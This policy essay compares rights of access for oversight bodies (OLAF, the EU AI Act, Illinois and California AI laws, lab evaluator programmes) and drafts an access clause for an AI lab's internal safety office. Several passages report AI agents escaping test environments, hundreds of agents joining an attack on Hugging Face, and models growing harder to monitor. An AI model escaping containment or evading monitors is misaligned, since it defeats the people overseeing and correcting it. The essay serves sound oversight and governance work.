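The current wording of OLAF's right of access inside the EU institutions differs from the wording the Court of Justice upheld in 2003. Some changes date from 2013 and others from 2020.

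| | 1999 regulation | Text in force |
|---|---|---|
| Information covered | "any information" that the institutions hold | Only "relevant" information and data, on the matter under investigation |
| Storage | Copies of "any data medium" | The right of access itself applies to every type of medium |
| Institution's own rules | OLAF has access "provided that" it complies with them | Investigations must follow them, but the proviso is gone |
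| Private devices | Not mentioned | Work use only, under the institution's conditions |
| Opening a case | The Director decides; the Court added a need for serious suspicions | "Sufficient suspicion" |
| Information from staff | Oral | Oral and written |

Because of the wording on storage, a manager cannot argue that the clause excludes messages on a server or files in a cloud account. But he can now argue that the material is not "relevant", whereas the 1999 clause covered anything the institution held once OLAF had a proper investigation. The reasoning in the Vialto case helps OLAF on this point, though that ruling was about companies.

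The loss of the proviso probably helps OLAF, because an institution that has delayed its implementing decision can no longer cite a sentence that makes access conditional on the institution's own rules. The opposite is true for private devices, because a body that wanted to keep investigators away from its officials' phones would have an incentive not to write the required conditions.

The current text also addresses the system that the two banks had wanted. While OLAF is conducting an internal investigation, or considering a request to open one, the institution may not start a parallel inquiry into the same facts unless OLAF agrees. This keeps management from using its own auditors to reach witnesses before OLAF does. OLAF must also consider whether the institution is better placed to handle the case, so the auditors can still take small matters.

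The amendment also created a Controller, to whom people under investigation can complain that OLAF has broken its procedural rules. The Controller can recommend a remedy, and OLAF's Director-General must give reasons if he does not follow it. A complaint does not suspend the investigation. This is a sensible arrangement for access, because an official with a real grievance can pursue it without shutting investigators out, but it does little for an institution that objects to the request itself.

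In July 2025 the Commission began a wider review of the EU's anti-fraud bodies with a white paper on how OLAF, the prosecutor's office and the police and judicial agencies should divide their work. The evaluation of September 2026 was favourable, so rewriting the access clause does not look urgent. If the Commission does propose a rewrite, the Parliament and the Council will have to agree on the text, and the Parliament will again be negotiating over access to its own members' offices.

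## What access to AI labs do current laws and company promises give?

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine an AI company that refuses its requests for information, whereas nobody inside the EU institutions is fined for keeping OLAF's investigators out. In the United States, from 2028 Illinois will require large AI developers to open their files to auditors. California will certify auditors but won't require anyone to hire them.

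All of these rights belong to outsiders. Regulators and auditors investigate a limited question and leave when they have answered it. An internal safety office would work at the lab all year, but it would report to the managers it checks. None of these laws gives such an office any right of access.

### The Commission's right to ask questions

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the Act against providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists three escalating powers, starting with requests for information.

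That first power is in *Article 91* of the Act (European Commission online edition). The Commission may request the documentation that the Act requires providers to draw up, or "any additional information that is necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". It must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, specify the information it requires and set a deadline. The provider "shall supply the information requested".

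"Information" is wider than "records" in one useful way, because a company has to answer a question even if no existing document contains the answer. An American inspector general who wants such an answer has to rely on the weaker duty to assist. But the information must be necessary for checking compliance with this one law, and the article doesn't say who judges what is necessary. In practice the Commission has the advantage, since it words the request and can propose a fine if the company ignores it.

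The drawback is that the company writes the answer, so the Commission gets only an extract. The company is still responsible for an incomplete reply, even when its lawyers send it.

### The right to test the model

*Article 92* of the EU AI Act (European Commission edition) lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, either to check compliance when the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient or to investigate EU-wide risks. The Commission may request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API lets other programs use a model, so API access alone gives an evaluator roughly the access a paying customer has.

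The other "technical means" therefore matter a great deal, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) spells them out. Access may include:

- the source code;
- the model weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system during an interaction.

The Commission's access may also extend to "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". This is the best wording in any of the AI rules, because it states outright the standard that Cuffari, at Homeland Security, could only infer from the words "available to". Because the regulation says "may", the Commission has to ask for that level each time and show that it is appropriate to the evaluation.

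The regulation also requires the provider to make sure that no technical or other constraint would "materially impede an appropriate evaluation", and it lets the Commission set minimum speeds and capacity in advance. A company that offered a login so slow that testers could run only a few prompts an hour would be in breach.

The Commission can require the provider to switch off logging of what the evaluators do, "to the extent necessary" for the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. OIOS has similar protection for its access to UN data. The rule carries more risk at an AI lab, because access logs are also how a company would notice someone stealing the weights. The phrase "to the extent necessary" leaves room to argue about that risk.

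A request under Article 92 must state its "purpose and reasons", much like the scoping memo that Homeland Security wanted from Cuffari. The requirement burdens the Commission less, though, because testing a model doesn't involve a suspect who might be tipped off. The right also covers only "the general-purpose AI model concerned". Neither article mentions entering an office or interviewing an engineer.

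The provider must give access "without undue delay" and by a deadline the Commission sets for each case. The Commission may extend the deadline if the provider gives reasons before it passes. Providers can object to an expert they think is not independent, and the Commission must consider whether the expert has had contracts with any provider in at least the previous 12 months.

### What a refusal costs

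*Article 101*, in the European Commission's edition, sets fines for a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to answer a request, answers it misleadingly or withholds access to a model. The fine can be up to 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million.

Before it fines a company, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and give the company at least 21 days to reply. The company can then challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. If the matter is urgent and there is a risk of serious damage, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It needs only a preliminary finding that the company broke the Act. Refusing access might not count as urgent by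 itself, but refusing it after a serious incident could.

Article 91 requires each request to warn of fines for "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information, but not of the fine for failing to reply. A manager who reads only the request could conclude that ignoring it carries no fine.

The title of the AI Office's first letters, "Simple request for information", may have encouraged the mistaken belief that providers don't have to answer. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives that title and dates the letters to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. According to the Mondaq article, companies don't have to answer a "simple" request about certain AI systems built on top of models. But providers of the models themselves "shall" answer under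 Article 91 and can be fined under Article 101 if they don't, so the title probably changes nothing for them.

### The first months of use

One group of requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The other group went to companies that included developers of some of the most advanced models, and covered security, outside evaluations and how companies monitor a model after release, according to Mondaq.

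Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters in Lisbon in November that the companies had answered the questions about safety. On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) that had escaped from test environments. In the best-known case, more than 700 agents running on OpenAI's models joined an attack in July on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Virkkunen as saying that the companies had reported incidents but the Commission still lacked a full picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

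Part of her explanation was that the companies don't always know what their agents are doing. This limits any right to ask questions, because a company can comply fully and still leave out an escape that nobody noticed. Someone has to read the logs, and an office inside the lab is better placed to do that every week than a regulator in Brussels.

In its November questions, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which of them affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The same newsletter describes an open letter in which civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations and, if needed, fines. They also wanted the EU to be able to verify claims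 about computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

Both articles are untested in the sense used for the older clauses. No company is on record as refusing, and there is no sign that the Commission had used Article 92 by late November.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model still in testing, the stage at which the July attack began (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). A Commission official told the press that the office would not apply the rules during testing. But the Act applies if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face (Punto Informatico, *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*).

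That is a defensible reading of a law about products on a market, but it means the regulator's right to inspect begins only after the escape. Anyone who wants to check the test environment beforehand needs a different right of access, which for now only the company can grant.

### Illinois: an auditor whom the company hires

Illinois passed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in 2026 (LegiScan's *IL SB0315*). The law applies to developers with revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028 each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. DLA Piper (2026) calls the act the only American AI law that requires an outside audit. Developers that meet the thresholds later get 90 days to comply, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

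The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor "access to all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the company has published under the Act. What is "reasonably necessary" depends on the auditor's task, which is narrow. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* points out that the audit checks whether a developer follows its own published framework. The auditor doesn't test what the model can do or whether the safeguards are good enough, so a developer could refuse a request for raw test results on the ground that the audit doesn't need them. The Act names nobody to settle such a dispute.

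The developer may also impose "security protocols", including on-site review and limits on taking notes, copying or removing material. It may do so to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. These are real concerns, because a lab's main asset can be copied onto a few disks. But an auditor who may read a log on a company laptop, but not copy it or take notes, will struggle to prove what was in it. The Act doesn't require the protocols to be proportionate.

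| | AI Act, Article 91 | AI Act, Article 92 | Illinois audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets access | The Commission | The Commission and its experts | An auditor whom the developer hires |
| Object | Documentation and "any additional information" | One model, which can include its code and weights | "all materials reasonably necessary" |
| Who judges relevance | Nobody named; the Commission words the request | The Commission's decision lists the components | Nobody named |
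| Timing | A period set in each request | "without undue delay", within a set limit | A yearly audit; no deadline for files |
| Premises or systems | Neither | Systems, up to the level of employees | Review on the developer's premises, if it insists |
| Exceptions | None listed | None listed | None listed, but the developer sets security protocols |
| Remedy | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Same fine | Penalty for having no audit; none specifically for a withheld file |

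The remedy is the weakest part. The Attorney General can sue a developer that fails to have an audit for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. Withholding a document from the auditor isn't on the list of violations. The Attorney General could argue that an audit without the documents isn't an audit, but the auditor has no right to sue. The auditor can write about the withheld documents, because the audit report must describe the information reviewed and any material departures from the Act's requirements.

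Even then, the state may not see the full report. The developer publishes a redacted version and gives the same version to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The Act requires the developer to keep an unredacted copy but doesn't clearly entitle the state to it. The drafters evidently expected the state to hold some unredacted reports, because another section exempts those "in the possession of" the state from public records requests.

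Illinois does better than the EU on models that a company uses only internally. The developer's framework must cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. The developer must also send the state a summary of its internal risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.

A federal law could supersede these rules. DLA Piper describes a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress that would require large developers to hire federally licensed verification organisations. The Illinois Act already lets a company comply by following equivalent federal rules once the state has designated them.

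### California: verifiers without an access clause

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The law requires a state agency to write criteria by 2028 for recognising "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Senator Jerry McNerney's office called the law a first-in-the-nation framework for outside assessment.

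SB 813, as reproduced by GovBuddy, has no access clause and does not require any developer to "engage an IVO or to undergo a covered AI audit". A verifier therefore sees only what its contract with the developer allows. The same day, Newsom also signed AB 1405, which sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency (CIO Dive).

The developer has one reason to hire a verifier, since a court may treat an audit as relevant when someone sues over harm that a system caused. It is doubtful that this leads to good access, because a company that wants a credible audit for a lawsuit can still choose a verifier that asks for little. The law leaves the agency room to reduce this problem by making a minimum level of access a condition of recognition.

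### Promises without published terms

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed his company to embedded outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same (ANI, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, 2026). "Embedded" suggests the evaluators would work in the building with something like a staff login, which would be more access than the Illinois law gives an auditor. But neither company appears to have published the terms, so it is unclear whether the evaluators may look at models still in training, whether they can publish what they find, or what happens if a manager refuses a request.

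On 29 September six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so a company that kept its auditor away from a system would be breaking only a promise. No access terms for the auditor seem to be public.

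The board committee may be the useful part for an internal office, which needs someone other than the chief executive to complain to. That depends on whether the committee can order managers to hand over material.

### What METR got to see

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is a rare example of an outsider examining a lab's internal evidence. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* in August 2026. METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. It needed the agents' records, or data drawn from them, to do this, so OpenAI evidently shared a good deal, presumably by choice, since no American law gave METR a right to the material.

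*California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on Senator Jerry McNerney's website, reports that METR's investigation used about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI provided free. METR read the material with a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack.

Both facts limit what the investigation can prove, even if METR did everything right. An investigator who depends on the company for credits has to stop when the credits stop. A model may also judge closely related models poorly, if it shares their blind spots or reads their reasoning too charitably. METR may have had no better tool, and the free credits presumably let it read far more than it could otherwise have afforded.

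No access clause written before AI had to cover more records than an auditor could read. A right to "all records" was enough then, but with tens of thousands of agent messages it is of little use unless the auditor also has the means to process them. The budget cut at the US housing regulator raised a simpler version of the same problem.

Companies also have a reasonable worry about letting outsiders in. According to Punto Informatico, when Virkkunen listed organisations whose agents had got out of control, she included independent evaluators as well as labs. An evaluator with full access to a dangerous model needs containment at least as good as the lab's. This is a reason to have evaluators work on the lab's systems under its security rules, as an internal office would anyway.

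### An office inside the lab

The idea of an internal audit office for AI companies is older than these laws. In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), Jonas Schuett argued that developers should have auditors who are independent of senior management and report to the board. Such auditors could find weak risk controls, give the board a more accurate view of the danger and act as a contact point for outside auditors. Schuett borrowed the model from corporate governance, where internal audit is routine. He thought an internal audit function might not be enough, but that labs shouldn't skip so obvious a step.

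The Illinois Act doesn't require such an office, but it would give one some support. The yearly audit must assess the developer's internal controls, including the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for them. An auditor could therefore report that a developer has a safety office but that the office can't open the training logs.

The stronger support comes from the published framework, which must describe the company's internal governance practices. A developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces the same penalties as one that skips the audit. If a lab wrote its safety office's right of access into that framework, a manager who refused a request would put the company in breach of state law. The Attorney General could then sue, which is stronger enforcement than Cuffari could get. For that reason, a lab's lawyers will probably advise against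 putting the right in the framework.

The Act also forbids developers to retaliate against employees responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents when they tell the Attorney General about a violation or a specific danger to the public. This would cover safety office staff who report being refused access to a system, but the refusal would count as a violation only if the framework promised that access. Without that promise, the employee would need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger", which is hard to show about a system they have not been allowed to see.

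## Which phrases could an AI lab's safety statute copy, and which need changing?

No AI law gives a lab's internal safety office a right of access, so the lab has to write one into its safety statute, the rules that set up the office and give it powers. The lab can adapt most of the wording from the US, UN and EU clauses. It needs new text for deadlines, logins to live systems and the remedy after a refusal, because the older clauses have no rules on these or have rules that failed.

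OpenAI and Anthropic have also announced terms for the outside evaluators they promised in September 2026. Those terms show what managers hold back when they write the rules themselves.

The model clause has 11 paragraphs. In the table, "copied" means the older wording works almost unchanged, and "adapted" means the idea still applies but the wording needs changing.

| Paragraph | Status | Nearest precedent | How the precedent fared |
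|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Objects | General words copied, list new | US: "all records" and "other materials" | Nobody disputed what a record was, but managers refused logins |
| 2. Material outside the lab | Adapted | US: "available to" the agency | No dispute on record over contractors' files |
| 3. Live access | New | Commission's 2026 rule on employee-level access to models | Untested; at Homeland Security, "access" alone did not secure a login |
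| 4. Relevance | Adapted | UN: "as they consider necessary" | Largely untested |
| 5. People and reprisals | Copied | UN bulletin | Largely untested |
| 6. Deadlines | New | US: "timely" | Failed at Homeland Security |
| 7. Premises | Adapted | EU: "immediate and unannounced" | Held up against two banks in 2003, failed at the Parliament in 2011 |
| 8. Custody | Adapted | EU: copying and custody | No refusal on record inside the institutions |
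| 9. Conflicting rules | Adapted | US: notwithstanding clause and express-mention exception | Section 540 held up in 2016; Homeland Security apparently cited no secrecy law |
| 10. Security override | Adapted | US: Homeland Security and Energy overrides | No recorded use at Homeland Security |
| 11. Remedy | New | Baltimore's city charter | A trial judge enforced it after 14 months |

### What the office may see

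> Paragraph 1. The safety office has access to all records, data, systems and other materials that relate to the lab's models, training runs and safety measures. These include model weights and checkpoints; training code, configurations and logs; evaluation results; agent transcripts; monitoring alerts; and staff messages on the lab's work channels. This list does not limit the first sentence. Access to weights means running and examining them on the lab's own machines.

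A checkpoint is a copy of the model that the lab saves partway through training. A configuration is the set of choices behind a training run, such as the data and the rewards. An agent transcript is a record of what an AI agent wrote and did.

The list includes checkpoints and logs because oversight that starts with the finished model starts too late. Apollo Research, a group that tests whether AI models work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests on the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face attack because the problem arose much earlier in development. The list also includes alerts because some risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model.

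The case for access to weights is similar. In May, Apollo Research (2026) warned that governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control without deeper access. Apollo is not neutral, since it wants that access for its own work, but the July attack supports its point.

A lab's safety statute should mention staff messages explicitly, because management is otherwise likely to leave them out. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI offers its evaluators checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and technical documentation. But Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal staff messages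 on Slack. Evaluators would probably need those messages to learn why an engineer switched off an alert, since a log may record only that it happened.

> Paragraph 2. The right covers material the lab holds and material it can obtain from a cloud provider, a contractor or an affiliated company. The lab shall write the safety office's access into every contract for computing power, data or model testing.

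A manager could argue over whether "can obtain", like the American "available to", covers files closed to the lab's own staff, so the second sentence writes the access into the contract.

Contracts with outside companies matter more for a lab's safety office than for the older offices. Inspectors general and OLAF have legal powers over outside companies, but a safety office has none over a cloud company, which never agreed to the lab's statute. A provider whose building serves many customers will probably refuse to let one customer's inspectors walk around it, so the lab may have to settle for a promise to preserve logs and deliver them on request.

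> Paragraph 3. Access includes a standing, read-only login to the live systems that hold this material, with the widest reading permissions that any employee has for it. The office may also ask for full copies and extracts. An extract does not replace the login.

The refusals at Homeland Security showed that "access" alone may not include a login, so the statute has to mention the login and specify its level of access.

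A vague level of access is not enough in a statute. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. The terms OpenAI announced in November limit access to agreed claims, specific models and set periods (UA.News, *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the voluntary programme but concluded that it does not meet Altman's pledge.

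Anthropic's terms are closer to what a safety office needs. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the company compared this arrangement to regulators' permanent inspectors in the largest banks. But an office with the same access as the risk team can't see anything that team can't. Paragraph 3 therefore sets the office's access by reference to the employee who can read the most.

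The login is read-only because an auditor's account that can change a system is a danger, as with the privileged accounts at US border control. When the office wants to test a model, engineers can set up a separate copy under paragraph 5.

### Who decides what is relevant, and who must talk

> Paragraph 4. The safety office decides which material it needs. It does not have to give management reasons for a request to read.

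Paragraph 4 extends the UN's phrase "as they consider necessary", which covers information and explanations, to records and systems as well. Its second sentence is meant to address the scoping memo that Kristi Noem wanted from her inspector general.

OpenAI's rule lets evaluators see what bears on an agreed claim, which suits outsiders on a short project. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a pilot at OpenAI that has six people and lasts four months. An internal office works all year and has to find problems that nobody has agreed to look for.

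> Paragraph 5. The office's staff have direct and prompt access, in private, to everyone who works for the lab. Everyone who works for the lab shall give the office's staff the information, explanations and technical help that the staff consider necessary. Nobody may take action against a person for cooperating with the office.

Nearly all of this wording comes from the 1994 UN bulletin. The phrases "in private" and "technical help" are new. The American clause requires technical help only where practicable.

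OpenAI's evaluators may talk only to employees whom the company has approved. Boise State Public Radio reports that if anyone else approaches them, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that the evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, but management would still learn from such a request who has something to say.

Recent but disputed evidence supports the rule against reprisals. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

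An outsider can't easily tell the real reason for a dismissal. A lab could add a rule that the outside panel described in paragraph 11 must review the dismissal of anyone who cooperated with the office in the previous year. This would delay some deserved dismissals, and a few employees might talk to the office mainly to gain the protection.

### Deadlines, doors and evidence

> Paragraph 6. Management shall give access to a live system, or hand over material that may soon disappear, within 24 hours of a request. It shall hand over other material within five days. Only the safety office may extend a deadline. Failure to respond by the deadline counts as a refusal.

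Paragraph 6 sets its deadlines in days because the word "timely" let Homeland Security keep Cuffari's investigators waiting for eleven months. The lengths of the deadlines are a judgement, without precedent. They are in calendar days because training runs continue through weekends. The rule on extensions has a precedent in the UN's 1994 bulletin, which requires managers who need more time to answer an OIOS report to ask OIOS itself.

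> Paragraph 7. The office's staff may enter any office or data centre that the lab controls, at any time and without notice.

> Paragraph 8. Once the office requests material, nobody may delete or change it, and any automatic deletion stops. The office may order a full copy made on the lab's own storage and seal it.

"Without notice" and the idea of custody come from OLAF's clause. The Parliament showed in 2011 that a right of entry achieves little if people at the premises refuse and nobody overrules them, so paragraph 7 depends on the remedy in paragraph 11.

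OLAF can take custody of data only once its investigators have reached it. Paragraph 8 applies earlier, from the time of the request, because computers delete logs on a schedule even when nobody is trying to hide them. Managers tend to treat whether the evidence survives and who may read it as one question, and a sealed copy separates the two. Storage is the main cost, since the logs of a large training run can be enormous.

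### What "notwithstanding" can do in a lab

> Paragraph 9. These rights apply despite any other rule, policy or agreement of the lab, whenever the lab adopted it. Only a provision of this statute that names the safety office and expressly limits its access can restrict them. If a law or another party's contractual right forbids access, management shall identify that law or right, hand over everything it does not cover, and seek any consent or exception it allows.

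The first two sentences follow the 2016 US text. During the dispute over the word "all", the Heritage Foundation's *The Obama Administration's Defiance of Inspectors General* proposed granting access either unless Congress explicitly denied it or "notwithstanding any other law". Congress used both ideas, and a lab should too.

The third sentence is new, and a lab needs it because a company's statute cannot override the law. An act of Congress can override other acts because it ranks equally with them. A company's statute is a set of bylaws or a board decision and ranks below every law of the country where the company works, so adding "notwithstanding any other provision of law" would have no effect.

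The clause can still defeat a good deal:

- need-to-know policies and restricted project lists;
- a manager's instruction to keep a file inside one team;
- the confidentiality agreements that employees sign with the lab, because the lab is the party entitled to the secrecy and can waive it.

Refusals based on non-disclosure agreements, which the FBI also tried, would therefore fail wherever the agreement is the lab's to waive.

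A lab's statute can't override privacy law, export controls, court orders, the rules on classified work for a government or contracts with other companies. Suppose a hospital uses the lab's agents under a contract that lets only support engineers see patient data, and the safety office wants the agents' transcripts. If the lab hands over the full transcripts, it breaks the contract and may break the law, even if its statute gives the office access. Under paragraph 9, management would remove the patient data, hand over the rest and ask the hospital's permission for more. Paragraph 2 would add the office to the contract at the next renewal.

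This right is weaker than an inspector general's, but perhaps not by much, since exceptions in the American secrecy laws already allowed most of the access in dispute in 2015. The duty to look for such exceptions could provide much of the access that the American text provides by overriding the law.

Anthropic's terms for METR deny it access to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. A lab's own oversight office has a better claim than METR to see the last two. Its staff work for the company that owns the architecture. The company is also the lawyers' client, so showing legal advice to the office's staff should be less likely to forfeit the privilege than showing it to an outsider.

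A joint lab run by several governments or companies can be in a stronger or weaker position, depending on how it is set up. If governments create it by treaty, the treaty can make the access clause prevail over their national laws or oblige them to change those laws. OLAF's regulation rested on the EU treaties when it prevailed over the two banks. But if the treaty merely lets the lab's director issue the statute, the clause will resemble the UN's and may have as little force over bodies with their own boards. In a joint venture between companies, the statute binds only the venture, so it doesn't cover the parent companies' models and staff unless the parents sign up too.

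An ordinary law can also back the clause, as in Illinois if a developer writes the clause into its published framework, but privacy law would still apply.

### A security override and a remedy

> Paragraph 10. Only the chief executive may withhold specific material if showing it to the office would create a serious risk of theft of the lab's models or would warn a member of the office who is under investigation. The chief executive shall send signed reasons to the office and to the outside panel within 24 hours of the deadline in paragraph 6. The material stays under seal. The override ends after 14 days unless the panel extends it. Management has no other power to refuse.

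The written reasons and the notice to an outside body come from the American overrides. The limit to "specific material" comes from the Energy Secretary's version, which is narrower than Homeland Security's. Sending the reasons straight to the outside body follows the CIA's statute, but the expiry date is new.

Sending the reasons early helps both sides. When James Percival answered Cuffari in January 2026, his assistant asked that the letter go to Congress if Cuffari reported the dispute, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General.

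UA.News reports that OpenAI may withhold material from Apollo because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, but agreed not to conceal data merely because it is unfavourable. That promise is worth copying into a lab's statute as a ban. The intellectual property ground would not suit an internal office, because nearly everything in a lab is intellectual property.

> Paragraph 11. If management misses a deadline, or the office contests an override, an outside panel decides within five days, and its decision binds the lab. If management does not comply within two days, the lab shall pause the training run or model concerned until management complies. The panel may enforce its decisions in court under a contract with the lab. It may disclose that there was a refusal without revealing the material.

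The board's non-executive members could appoint the panel for single terms, and at least one panel member should be able to read a training log. The panel needs a contract because an office inside a company is normally not a separate legal person and so can't sue the company. Like Baltimore's inspector general, the panel would also need its own lawyers.

The right to publish is based on the terms that METR and Apollo obtained. METR may publicly question a redaction that Anthropic requires, without disclosing the redacted text, and Apollo may explain the conditions and limits of its work.

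No older clause has anything like the pause. It is included because Baltimore's lawsuit took 14 months, and a training run may finish in a fraction of that time. But the sanction is severe because idle computing power is expensive. The panel may therefore hesitate to rule against management, knowing that a pause will follow.

### A refusal, day by day

In this invented case, a lab is training a model on its own computers. On a Monday, a monitoring alert shows that agents in the run tried to reach an outside website. The safety office tries to open the logs and finds that the security team has moved the run into a restricted area. The system deletes each log after 14 days.

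| Day | What happens | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The office asks for its login back. Automatic deletion stops. | 3, 8 |
| 1 | The 24 hours end. The security chief refuses and wants a memo on what the office suspects. The office owes him no memo, and he has no power to refuse. The office tells the chief executive and the panel, and orders a sealed copy of the logs. | 4, 6, 8, 10 |
| 2 | The chief executive signs an override for all the logs, arguing that they reveal the lab's network defences. The office and the panel receive the reasons the same day. | 10 |
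| 3 | The office contests the override. | 11 |
| 8 | The panel accepts the override for the files on network defences. It rejects it for the agents' transcripts, the reward settings and the alerts. | 10, 11 |
| 9 | The login works again, except for the defence files. | 3 |
| 10 | If the login were still closed, the lab would have to pause the run. | 11 |

After nine days, the office gets most of what it wanted and has lost none of the evidence. But the run continues during that time, and nine days may be too long if the agents are still looking for a way to escape. An access clause can't solve that. The power to stop a run on suspicion belongs in a separate part of the statute, and a lab that gives its office that power will have fewer arguments about logs.

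If the lab had copied one of the older clauses with only the names changed, the request would have stalled.

| Clause | Where it stalls | Who hears next, and when | The logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | Day 1: the security chief offers an extract or asks for reasons, and "timely" sets no limit | The chief executive on day 1; the body in Congress's place on day 31 | Deleted on day 14 |
| UN | Day 1: the head of the office demands compliance, and nothing follows | The chief executive, with no time limit; the governing body in the next annual report | Deleted on day 14 |
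| EU | Day 0: the investigators have the right to enter and copy, but security keeps them out | A court, if someone with the power to sue does so | Safe if the investigators get in, otherwise deleted on day 14 |

An official override would not speed up the American version. If the chief executive signed one on day 2, the office might have to wait until day 9 for the reasons, and the body that takes Congress's place might not get them until day 39.

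The UN clause works best of the three at first in this case, because the security chief could not claim that the office needed his clearance or had to prove relevance. It then fails because nothing enforces the demand for compliance. The chief executive is also very unlikely to overrule the security chief when both want the run to finish.

Under OLAF's clause, the office would either save the evidence on the first day or not at all. Without an alert, it could not open a case on "sufficient suspicion", and it would have no right to enter for a routine check of a healthy run. The lab's managers would also have written some of the conditions, in the lab's equivalent of an implementing decision.

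### Leaks, fishing and lists that age

A lab's security chief has a serious argument against giving a safety office such broad access. Whoever steals the weights has the model, and every extra login gives a thief another way in. The safety office's accounts would be the most useful ones to steal, because they would cover every project, while a researcher usually sees only one. The risk is therefore larger than the headcount suggests, even if the office adds only a dozen people to the several hundred researchers who already have much of this access.

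Paragraph 1 meets part of the objection by keeping the weights on the lab's machines. The statute can also restrict access to named users and approved devices, and limit what each person can reach. METR already works under such controls. According to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026), staff can reach most services only from devices approved in advance, and its evaluation platform shows researchers transcripts only from models they are authorised to see. OpenAI's protocols for evaluators include a secure on-site environment, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. RUSI's *Secure third party access to frontier AI* (2026) offers a matrix of access and risk that a lab could use to match controls to each kind of access. RUSI developed the matrix in workshops, as part of a project that involved 39 experts. The statute should also bind the office's staff to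 secrecy after they leave, as the European Union does with OLAF's staff.

These controls have drawbacks. If each investigator sees only some models, nobody may notice that the same fault has appeared in two of them. The office would also work on machines that management runs, so managers could watch what it reads. OIOS avoids this by keeping the only record of its access to UN data, but a lab needs access records to detect theft. A compromise is to send the detailed record to the panel and give the security team only automatic alarms about bulk copying, though someone who copies slowly might not trigger them.

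Percival's phrase "fishing expeditions" points to a different worry, that an office with no duty to explain itself will waste engineers' time or trawl through colleagues' private remarks. For logs and test results the worry is weak, because reading them through a login takes up nobody else's time. For staff messages it is much stronger. The clause could therefore treat messages separately, with an addition to paragraph 4:

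> Before the office reads staff messages, its head shall sign an authorisation that states the subject and the period, and file it with the panel.

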